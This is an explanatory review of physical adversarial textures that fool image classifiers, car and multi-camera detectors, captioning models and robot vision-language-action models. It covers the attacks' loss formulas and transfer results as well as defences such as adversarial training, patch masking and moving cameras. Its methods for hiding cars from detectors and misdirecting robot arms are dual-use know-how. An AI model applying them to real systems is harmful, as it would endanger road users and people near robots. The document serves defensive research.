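Both sides of the dispute use "texture" to mean fine, repeated patterns such as fur or skin, but a mesh's texture can also include edges, rings and other small shapes. TT3D can therefore paint either kind of cue, so whether it can work doesn't depend on which side is right. The dispute does matter for what people would see, because fine patterns can pass for an unusual material, whereas knobs and rings are parts of a recognisable thing.

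*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes the shape information a network contains from the shape information that affects its answer. According to Burgert and colleagues' summary of this line of work, deeper layers contain shape features, but the network doesn't use them consistently. A classifier that calls the loaf a stove may therefore still contain information about the loaf's shape, which would make its answer a real error even where the paint looks somewhat like a stove.

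Burgert and colleagues' method would also work on TT3D's objects. Smoothing the pictures removes fine patterns but leaves larger painted shapes. If most of the smoothed pictures still got the target label, the features causing it would probably be large enough for people to see, and the next step would be to ask people what those features look like.

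## Do adversarial textures also fool detectors, captioning models and robots?

Adversarial textures can make detectors miss a car and make robots fail at a task, sometimes even when the attacker had no access to the model. Outside classification, it is much rarer for an attack to make an unseen model give a specific wrong answer that the attacker chose. TT3D's objects did this to a detector and a captioning model, but the tests were brief. Most later studies only try to hide an object or disrupt a system.

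### TT3D on a detector and a captioning model

An object detector draws boxes around the things in a picture and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Ordinary detectors have a fixed list of labels, but a zero-shot detector takes its labels as text, so a user can ask it to look for a stove even if nobody trained it on a "stove" class. Huang and colleagues tested TT3D's objects on Grounding DINO, a zero-shot detector, and on BLIP, a model that writes captions for pictures.

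Both tests used a plain white background. Grounding DINO detected the target label with a score above 0.5, the threshold for success, 76.94% of the time. For captioning, the researchers rendered 100 objects from three random viewpoints each, and BLIP included the target label in 97 of the 300 captions (32.33%).

The lower figure is the better evidence because BLIP could have written anything, and a caption for a loaf of bread seldom mentions a stove by chance. The scoring would not count "oven" as "stove", but it would count "a loaf of bread on a stove" even though BLIP had recognised the bread. If two pictures of the same object have a correlation of 0.36, as in the earlier example with printed objects, the 300 captions carry as much information as about 174 independent ones, and the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points.

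The detection result is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues don't say what text they gave the detector. If the text was only "stove", Grounding DINO had to match the one object in the picture against a single word, while a classifier has to score "stove" above 999 other labels. A detector can also give high scores to both "bread" and "stove" for the same object, so it may still detect the bread after a successful attack. Running the same text on the unaltered objects would show how often the detector matches them to the wrong label without an attack, but the paper doesn't report this baseline. It also doesn't specify which surrogate the attack used in either test.

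Even so, the chosen label carried over to two models that produce a different kind of output from the classifiers in TT3D's search, which is targeted transfer across tasks, at least for BLIP.

### Hiding a car from a detector

Most studies of adversarial textures for detectors paint cars so that the detector misses them. Researchers call this adversarial camouflage, although it hides the car only from software. Such evasion is a form of untargeted attack. For example, the search by Lou and colleagues lowers the detector's confidence in the correct class for the box that best overlaps the car.

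Lou and colleagues published two such attacks, PGA in 2025 and R-PGA in 2026. Both reconstruct the car with 3D Gaussian splatting. The researchers had full access to one detector, YOLOv3, and tested the camouflage on five others. For each attack they took 4,320 pictures in CARLA, a driving simulator, covering six kinds of weather, four distances from 5 to 20 metres, and views from all around and above.

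The table gives average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when the attack works better. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. RAUCA-E2E, an attack by another group, optimises a flat texture map and does not use splatting.

| Camouflage | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | Average of five unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.525 | 0.651 |
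| PGA | 0.032 | 0.182 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.112 | 0.146 |
| R-PGA | 0.023 | 0.077 |

PGA hid the car from its surrogate detector better than RAUCA-E2E did, but RAUCA-E2E did better on four of the five unseen detectors. Splatting by itself therefore doesn't seem to improve transfer. R-PGA's advantage comes from what Lou and colleagues added to PGA. Without the simulated lighting changes, R-PGA's attack was weaker, and average AP over all six detectors rose from 0.068 to 0.126.

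Another addition deals with the angles from which a texture fails despite a good average. Lou and colleagues found that three earlier attacks failed from similar angles, so some views of a car seem to be hard for any camouflage. R-PGA keeps a running score $s_i$ of how badly the attack does in each combination of angle, distance and light. It then picks combination $i$ for the next step with probability

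$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If there were only two combinations, with scores of 2 and 0, the search would pick the harder one 88% of the time. Replacing this rule with uniform sampling raised the average AP from 0.068 to 0.097.

The camouflage had much less effect on two larger models. AP fell by 28% on GLIP (from 0.939 to 0.675) and 17% on DINO (from 0.899 to 0.742), compared with 88% for the five unseen detectors in the table. Lou and colleagues describe the result as "effectively compromising even the most advanced large-scale vision systems", which is too strong because both detectors still found most of the cars.

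The physical test of R-PGA used printed stickers on a 1:24 scale model of an Audi, with about 1,200 photographs per method taken from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres for a real car. R-PGA lowered the detector's average precision (AP) from 0.913 to 0.284. The 2023 attack ACTIVE came second with 0.328, although the paper names RAUCA-E2E (0.345) as the closest competitor. The only detector tested was YOLOv3, the surrogate, so the test shows that the pattern still works when printed, but not that the printed pattern fools other detectors.

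### Cars with several cameras

Many self-driving systems combine pictures from several cameras. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked models that merge six camera pictures into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map, a grid of learned numbers laid out like a plan of the road from above. Other parts of the model use the map to detect vehicles or mark the area they cover, a task called segmentation.

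Their method, BEVCA, attacks the map instead of the final detections. In a simulator, the researchers made two versions of every scene, one with the camouflaged car and one without it. The search then reduces the difference between the two maps around the car's position:

$$L = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \big| B^{car}_i - B^{empty}_i \big|$$

Here $B^{car}$ and $B^{empty}$ are the two maps and $R$ is the set of map entries near the car. If the loss reached zero, the map would look as though the car were not there.

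The choice of $R$ was crucial because the car affects only about 3% of the map. When the search compared whole maps, the surrogate's AP fell only from 0.618 to 0.612. When it compared only the part within 15 metres and 15 degrees of the car, as seen from the vehicle with the cameras, the AP fell to 0.191. Attacking the detection scores directly lowered the AP only to 0.564.

The table shows some of the simulation results. The detection score is again AP, but it measures the distance between the predicted and true positions on the ground, so the numbers aren't comparable with R-PGA's. The segmentation score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas.

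| Victim | Task | Ordinary paint | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (surrogate) | Detection | 0.618 | 0.191 |
| BEVFormer-small | Detection | 0.721 | 0.285 |
| BEVFormer-tiny | Detection | 0.514 | 0.381 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | Segmentation | 0.509 | 0.253 |
| Cross View Transformer | Segmentation | 0.609 | 0.307 |
| SinBEVT | Segmentation | 0.570 | 0.273 |

The segmentation results are more impressive because the three segmentation models differ from the surrogate in design and task, while the unseen detection models are all versions of BEVFormer, like the surrogate. The segmentation models do share the surrogate's use of a bird's-eye map. The attacker therefore has to assume that the victim model uses such a map, but doesn't need access to the model.

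Lyu and colleagues had first retrained all the models briefly on simulated images, because the original versions performed poorly in the simulator. The retraining could have made the attacked models more alike, but the attack also worked on the original versions. It cut BEVFormer-base's AP from 0.309 to 0.080 and the segmentation scores by between 41% and 72%.

The researchers then covered a full-size Audi with the printed pattern and photographed it with a six-camera rig. They counted the attack as successful when a model detected the car in its ordinary paint but not with the camouflage. The attack succeeded 49.6% of the time on the surrogate model and did no worse on three unseen models, averaging 51.2%. CNCA, an older camouflage designed against single-camera detectors, averaged 35.8% on the same three models.

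Some of that success may come from the unusual paint, since loud colours might confuse a detector even if nobody had optimised the pattern. A randomly coloured car would have been a useful control. The test also measured missed detections, not their effect on driving. The experiments with stop signs showed that a car's tracking software can make up for many missed frames.

### One texture for several models and tasks

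An attacker can also include several detectors in the search. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* introduces JMOF, which chooses them by comparing their gradients. It starts with the least similar pair, then repeatedly adds the detector that differs most from those already chosen. This selected YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet. Adding a fifth detector helped little. Attacks built on two closely related detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, transferred far worse than attacks built on dissimilar pairs.

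Gradients from dissimilar surrogates often conflict. Two detectors' gradients might match on the roof but conflict on the doors. JMOF therefore divides the texture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and balances the gradients separately in each square. An attack counted as successful if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%. With the squares, the camouflage succeeded 82.1% of the time on unseen convolutional detectors and 80.0% on unseen transformers. Balancing the gradients over the whole texture at once gave rates of 71.0% and 73.7%.

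The rate on the four surrogates was lower, at 76.8%, although it is usually higher on surrogates than on unseen models. The selection method may explain this, because it favours detectors that differ from the rest. These may be harder to fool with a shared pattern than the more typical detectors left for testing.

On a printed 1:18 scale model, the success rates were 72.8% on the unseen convolutional detectors and 70.6% on the unseen transformers. This is stronger evidence of physical transfer than R-PGA's test, because the search did not use these detectors. It is still only evidence of evasion, since none of these vehicle attacks is designed to make a detector assign the car a particular label.

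Attacking the final scores mattered more than attacking the inner layers in JMOF, but it hardly worked in BEVCA. JMOF's search lowers both the detectors' final scores and the activity in their inner layers. When the search left out the final scores, success on unseen convolutional detectors fell from 82.1% to 41.7%, and when it left out the inner layers, success fell to 68.8%. A likely reason for the different result in BEVCA is that multi-camera models differ from ordinary detectors in how the picture of the car reaches the output, so a result for one kind of system may not hold for the other.

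The JMOF researchers also tested segmentation and depth estimation (predicting how far away each point in a picture is). Using two detectors as surrogates lowered the segmentation scores of three models by very different amounts. The table gives these scores in per cent, alongside those from a search that used one detector and one segmentation model, KNet.

| Surrogates | KNet | SAN | MaskFormer |
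|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary car) | 83.8 | 84.4 | 85.1 |
| Two detectors | 71.4 | 80.4 | 54.7 |
| One detector and KNet | 37.9 | 63.2 | 27.1 |

SAN was barely affected until the search included a segmentation model. The error in depth estimation likewise rose from 7.9 when the search used only detectors to 56.7 when it included a depth model. Most of the effect comes from attacking the second task directly, although the researchers describe it as generalising across tasks. BEVCA's results on segmentation are a better example of transfer between tasks, because its search used only a detection model.

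### Robots that act on what they see

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs commands for a robot's arm, so an error in its output can make the arm move wrongly. *Tex3D* attacks these models by altering the texture of an object that the robot handles. The attack is white-box, but the researchers also tested whether it transfers between robot models.

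Let $a_t$ be the command that the model gives at time $t$ with the ordinary object, and $a'_t$ the command with the altered one. The method has an untargeted and a targeted version:

$$\text{untargeted: } \max \sum_t w_t \lVert a'_t - a_t \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } \min \sum_t w_t \lVert a'_t - a^{*}_t \rVert$$

where $a^{*}_t$ is the attacker's chosen command. Both versions average over several camera views. The weights $w_t$ are higher when the picture is changing quickly or the speed of change shifts suddenly, for example when the gripper starts to grasp or lift something. An error at such a moment is more likely to ruin the task than one while the arm is crossing empty space.

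The robot simulator, MuJoCo, can't compute gradients for an object's colours, so the program renders the object separately in Nvdiffrast, TT3D's renderer, with the same position and lighting. It then pastes the result into the simulator's image.

The highest failure rate that the researchers report across simulated and real robots is 96.7%. Ordinary colour changes and random noise did much less harm. BEVCA's test with a real car lacked controls like these. A robot counts as failing whether it drops a cup or carries it exactly where the attacker wants, so the 96.7% doesn't show that an attacker can choose the movement.

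*Tex3D* is also relevant to why TT3D's objects transfer. To prevent overfitting, *Tex3D* changes one colour per vertex instead of every pixel of the texture map, whereas Huang and colleagues blame vertex colours for overfitting. Both could be right if what matters is how far each change spreads. A vertex colour blends into the surrounding triangles and so covers many pixels of a texture map, but TT3D's grid and MLP can spread a change further.

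Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, attacked a simpler robot model that takes no instructions. They trained it in simulation to guide a gripper to a can of tomato soup, using a camera on the robot's wrist. Their adversarial object is a mustard bottle elsewhere in the scene. The attack is white-box and targeted, and its aim is to make the gripper go to the bottle. The main part of the loss is

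$$L = 1 - \cos\theta + 0.1\,d$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gripper's heading and the direction of the bottle, and $d$ is the distance to it. If distances are in metres, a gripper that is 0.4 metres away and points 60 degrees off has a loss of 0.54. At 0.1 metres, pointing straight at the bottle, the loss is 0.01. A smaller term shifts the regions of the picture that most influence the model from the can to the bottle.

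Targeted attacks on classifiers are harder than untargeted ones, but against a robot with a moving camera, a targeted attack could be the better choice even for someone who only wants the robot to fail. If the texture merely sent the gripper in a wrong direction, the bottle could leave the camera's view and the robot might find the can again. A texture that draws the gripper towards the bottle stays in view.

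The bottle also has to work over a wide range of distances, and it starts each run of the search between 25 and 80 centimetres from the gripper. Fine details blur at a distance, so Lee and colleagues begin with mostly distant starting positions, where only broad patterns matter, and move to nearer ones in five stages. If their sampling formula covers the range evenly, the average starting distance falls from about 72 to 33 centimetres.

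Their test measures disruption and control separately. Disruption is the share of runs in which the robot fails to reach the can, and control is the share in which it goes to the bottle. They use 500 runs for each setting and include only starting positions from which the robot normally succeeds, so its ordinary mistakes don't inflate either score. They report that the attack also works in black-box tests and in the real world. Getting a robot that runs an unseen model to go to the bottle would be a form of targeted transfer, but a looser one than TT3D's, because a scene contains only a few objects that the gripper could approach.

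### Painted objects and stored scenes

All of these attacks produce a pattern that somebody could put on a real surface. CLOAK and DAGGER, two attacks from 2025, instead tamper with 3D scenes that exist only as data, stored as Gaussian splats. The attacker has to be able to change the stored scene, but doesn't have to deal with a printer, changing light or camera noise.

Editing a stored scene also allows changes that paint does not, such as colours that vary with viewing direction, which Lou and colleagues had to remove from R-PGA. An altered scene could look normal from one side and adversarial from another, so a high success rate on a stored scene is weak evidence that a physical object would work. The same is true of attacks on 3D vision-language models, which answer questions about a 3D scene, if the attack edits the scene's data rather than an object in front of the sensor.

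## What defences have been tried against adversarial objects?

Researchers have tried training models on harder pictures, cleaning the picture before classifying it, and moving the camera to get more views. Moving the camera worked best, but mainly in tests against small, flat patches. Huang and colleagues did not test TT3D against adversarially trained classifiers or purpose-built defences, so the evidence comes from attacks on face recognition, person detectors and robots.

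### Training on harder pictures

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples for the current model, trains the model to label them correctly, and repeats. It seems to hinder targeted transfer, since Byun and colleagues' flat images seldom produced the target label on classifiers trained this way. TT3D might succeed more often against them because it sets no hard limit on how far a colour can change.

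Ruan and colleagues apply the same idea to camera angles. Their training solves

$$\min_{W} \sum_i \max_{p_i} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_i}\big[L(f_W(I_i(v)), y_i)\big] + \lambda H(p_i) \Big)$$

where $W$ stands for the classifier's weights, $I_i(v)$ is a picture of object $i$ from viewpoint $v$, and $y_i$ is the correct label. The inner search looks for a distribution of viewpoints, $p_i$, from which the classifier does badly. The entropy $H$ rewards variety, so that the search doesn't settle on a single bad angle. The outer step trains the classifier on pictures from those viewpoints.

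The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs and on the worst views of objects that the training did not include.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, worst views | ViT, photographs | ViT, worst views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| With random views | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| With adversarial views | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

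The method loses almost no accuracy on ordinary photographs and adds no delay after training. The extra work is searching for bad views, which Ruan and colleagues shorten by updating only one object per class in each round. The gains on real video frames were much smaller, from 0.5 percentage points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras.

All these objects have their ordinary colours, so the results don't show that the classifier would resist an adversarial texture. Ruan and colleagues' own benchmark gives reason to doubt it, because models adversarially trained against small pixel changes did poorly from adversarial viewpoints, so resistance to one kind of change didn't carry over to the other.

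### Cleaning or masking the picture

The simplest filters process the whole picture. JPEG compression discards fine detail and blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which may destroy an adversarial pattern but leave the object recognisable. *Tex3D* tested JPEG compression, a median blur, added noise and fewer colour levels against its robot attack. With these filters, the robot still failed 86.6% to 87.3% of the time. The undefended OpenVLA model, which is probably the one used in the filter tests, failed 88.1% of the time on average. The small difference isn't surprising, because the attack's search had already included random blur.

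Masking methods try to find the adversarial region and remove it:

- Local gradient smoothing (LGS) suppresses areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, since adversarial patches tend to be busy.
- Jedi and IDBD look for areas with high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. An area of one colour has an entropy of 0 bits, and an area with 16 equally common values has 4 bits.
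- SAC and PatchZero train a second network to outline patches, then blank them out.

Feature norm clipping (FNC) works inside the model instead. Patches often produce unusually large internal values, so FNC caps them.

Masking suits an attack that covers a small part of the picture. If somebody wears adversarial glasses, the program can blank out the glasses and still recognise the face. TT3D's texture covers the whole object, so masking all of it would also remove the object.

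Masks can also remove harmless patterns. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, dressed simulated people in random, unoptimised patterns. An undefended detector found them with an average precision of 88.5%, compared with 48.5% when SAC was used.

### Moving the camera

An attack that works from one angle may fail from another, so a system could take several pictures and let them vote. Suppose that it takes five and accepts any label that at least three of them get. If the attack succeeds in each view with probability $p$, independently of the others, it wins the vote with probability

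$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

With $p = 0.3$, the attack wins the vote 16% of the time. With $p = 0.65$, about TT3D's average success rate on unseen classifiers, it wins 76% of the time. Voting therefore protects the system only if the attack fails in most views; otherwise it helps the attacker. Views of the same object are not independent, so both effects would be weaker in practice.

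Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, replace the vote with two trained networks. One combines each new picture with a running summary of the earlier ones and updates its answer. The other uses the summary to decide where to turn the camera next. In theory, the best choice is the view that most reduces the uncertainty about the label $y$:

$$H(y \mid b_{t-1}) - H(y \mid b_{t-1}, o_t)$$

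Here $b_{t-1}$ is the summary so far and $o_t$ is the new picture. If two identities are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A view that makes one of them 90% likely lowers it to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits.

Wu and colleagues tested this method, EAD, on simulated faces wearing adversarial glasses, with the attacker given full access to the face-recognition model. When EAD's camera moved at random and an ordinary model pooled the views, patches made without regard to 3D viewpoint succeeded only 4% to 8% of the time. The extra views alone were not enough against patches optimised over many 3D views, which succeeded 76.8% of the time. Training a network to combine the views cut that to 30.8%, training another to choose them cut it to 11.3%, and adding random patches to the training pictures cut it to 7.2%.

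EAD chooses each view for its immediate benefit and often returns to angles it has already tried. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, train the camera by trial and error over a longer sequence. The reward for each move is

$$r_t = L_{t-1} - \gamma L_t$$

where $L_t$ is the error after step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, normally close to 1. A move that lowers the error from 1.2 to 0.5 earns about 0.7, while a return to a familiar view that teaches the model nothing earns almost nothing. Their method, REIN-EAD, takes up to 16 steps, compared with four for EAD.

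The table compares defences in their face-recognition test. Impersonation is a targeted attack because the attacker must pass for one particular person, while dodging is untargeted and only requires avoiding recognition. The middle columns are for attacks with glasses optimised over 3D views, and the last column gives the highest impersonation rate that any attack reached. "Patch training" is adversarial training on faces with rectangular patches.

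| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Impersonation | Dodging | Impersonation, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 89.0% | 98.0% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 90.0% | 93.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| LGS | 83.5% | 30.6% | 77.9% | 48.8% |
| SAC | 86.8% | 64.6% | 78.6% | 67.7% |
| PatchZero | 87.6% | 45.8% | 57.1% | 92.9% |
| Patch training | 79.6% | 89.9% | 95.5% | 96.6% |
| EAD | 90.5% | 7.2% | 13.7% | 9.4% |
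| REIN-EAD | 89.0% | 7.4% | 13.5% | 7.4% |

Each attack rate comes from about 100 pairs of faces, so the gap between EAD and REIN-EAD is too small to mean much. LGS, SAC and PatchZero all reduce impersonation more than dodging. They may stop a targeted attack, in which the system mistakes the wearer for a chosen person, but still leave the system unable to recognise the wearer. Patch training lowered accuracy by nine points and gave no protection.

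EAD was less effective in a driving simulator, where the patches were on billboards. One attack lowered a detector's mean average precision from 46.6% to 30.6%, and EAD raised it to 39.4%, recovering just over half of the drop.

EAD would probably help less against TT3D. The glasses cover about 8% of the picture, so each new view also shows parts of the face that the attacker hasn't altered. TT3D alters every side of an object and samples viewpoints all around it during its search, whereas the 3D glasses were designed for turns of up to 15 degrees. In related tests in *Tex3D*, robots' failure rate with a flat patch fell from 100% to 67.4% when the camera angle changed. With textures on the object itself, the rate stayed at about 81% to 88% under changes of camera angle, object rotation and position. Three of TT3D's six researchers also worked on EAD, but EAD's tests used only patches.

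Moving the camera keeps accuracy high but takes time. If each move took half a second, four views would take 1.5 seconds and 16 views 7.5 seconds, plus the time to process every picture. A robot can often wait that long. A fixed security camera can't use this defence, and a car gets new views as it drives but can't choose them freely.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can look strong simply because nobody has designed an attack against it. Researchers therefore use adaptive attacks, which include the defence in the search. If $g$ is the program that cleans the picture, an adaptive version of EOT looks for a texture that solves

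$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid g(t(x')))\big]$$

Some defences have no useful gradient. PatchZero either blanks out a pixel or leaves it alone, so a slight change to the picture usually doesn't change which pixels it blanks out. An attacker can overcome this by running the real defence but using a simple approximation of it to compute the gradient. In the impersonation test, ordinary patches succeeded against PatchZero about 5% of the time, but an adaptive attack of this kind succeeded 89.8% of the time.

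Adaptive attacks can also be too weak to show a defence's true limit. In Wu and colleagues' test, the adaptive attack on SAC succeeded 48.0% of the time, while 3D glasses made without regard to SAC succeeded 64.6% of the time. An attacker who knows about SAC could still use those glasses, so 48.0% can't be the true limit. The same caution applies to EAD's low rates. Computing the exact gradient through a whole sequence of camera moves took too much memory, so Wu and colleagues averaged over random moves instead. They also tried attacking the two networks separately. An attacker with more computing power might do better.

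Zhang and colleagues show how much an adaptive attack can matter for printed textures. They first tested FNC against square patches on pictures of people. At the usual patch size, the detector's average precision was above 53% against every patch with FNC, compared with 37.3% without it. The advantage disappeared when the patch was 1.5 times as wide and the attacker knew about FNC. A board that large would look odd in real life, so they then tested clothes.

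They optimised textures for a shirt and trousers to hide the wearer from Faster R-CNN, a common detector, and printed several sets. They made one set against the undefended detector alone and another against three models at once: the undefended detector, one with FNC and one with adversarial training. Two people then turned in circles in front of a camera. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector drew no confident, well-placed box around the person.

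| Defence | Clothes made against the undefended detector | Clothes made against three models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| UDF (adds a protective frame to the picture) | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE (finds and clips unusual internal values) | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| FNC | 95.3% | 98.4% |
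| SAC | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard (detects patches) | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The second set of clothes defeated adversarial training in most frames, although tests with the first set alone would have suggested that it nearly solved the problem. Clothes made against the adversarially trained model alone defeated it in 76.6% of frames. The attacker also didn't need to know every defence, since the search used only two of the nine. SAC and NAPGuard didn't change the success rate of any printed set, perhaps because clothes covered in a pattern don't look like a person with a patch.

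The test was small. All the percentages are multiples of 1/128, so it probably used 128 frames for each combination, and neighbouring frames are much alike. The defences did best when the wearer stood side-on and showed the camera less of the pattern. Simulation was also a poor guide to the printed result. Jedi was the best defence against the second set in simulation but came fifth against the printed version.

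The study shows that a defence's results on small patches can't be relied on for textures that cover a whole object. It doesn't show that the same defences would fail against a targeted attack, because these clothes only have to hide a person, and making every defended detector mistake the wearer for a particular other object would be harder.

### Checking more than the picture

A depth sensor measures the distance to each point on a surface, so it records an object's shape but not its paint. TT3D works mainly through colour and keeps the shape close to the original. A depth sensor should therefore record the shape of a nearly ordinary loaf of bread, and a system could reject the label "stove" because the object is only 30 centimetres long. This check could not distinguish objects that differ only in paint, such as two round speed-limit signs.

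The case for depth sensors is mostly inferred from how TT3D works. The real robot in *Tex3D* had a single colour camera, so its failures don't show what a robot with a depth sensor would do. Depth-based models have weaknesses too, and *Tex3D* cites earlier attacks on point clouds, the sets of 3D positions that depth sensors produce.

*Tex3D* also suggests checking the robot's commands and blocking implausible or harmful movements. The paper doesn't test this defence, but it could limit the damage even if the system didn't detect the texture. It might stop a robot from flailing or driving its arm into the table. A targeted attack would be harder to catch, because *Tex3D* aims for plausible movements towards the wrong place.
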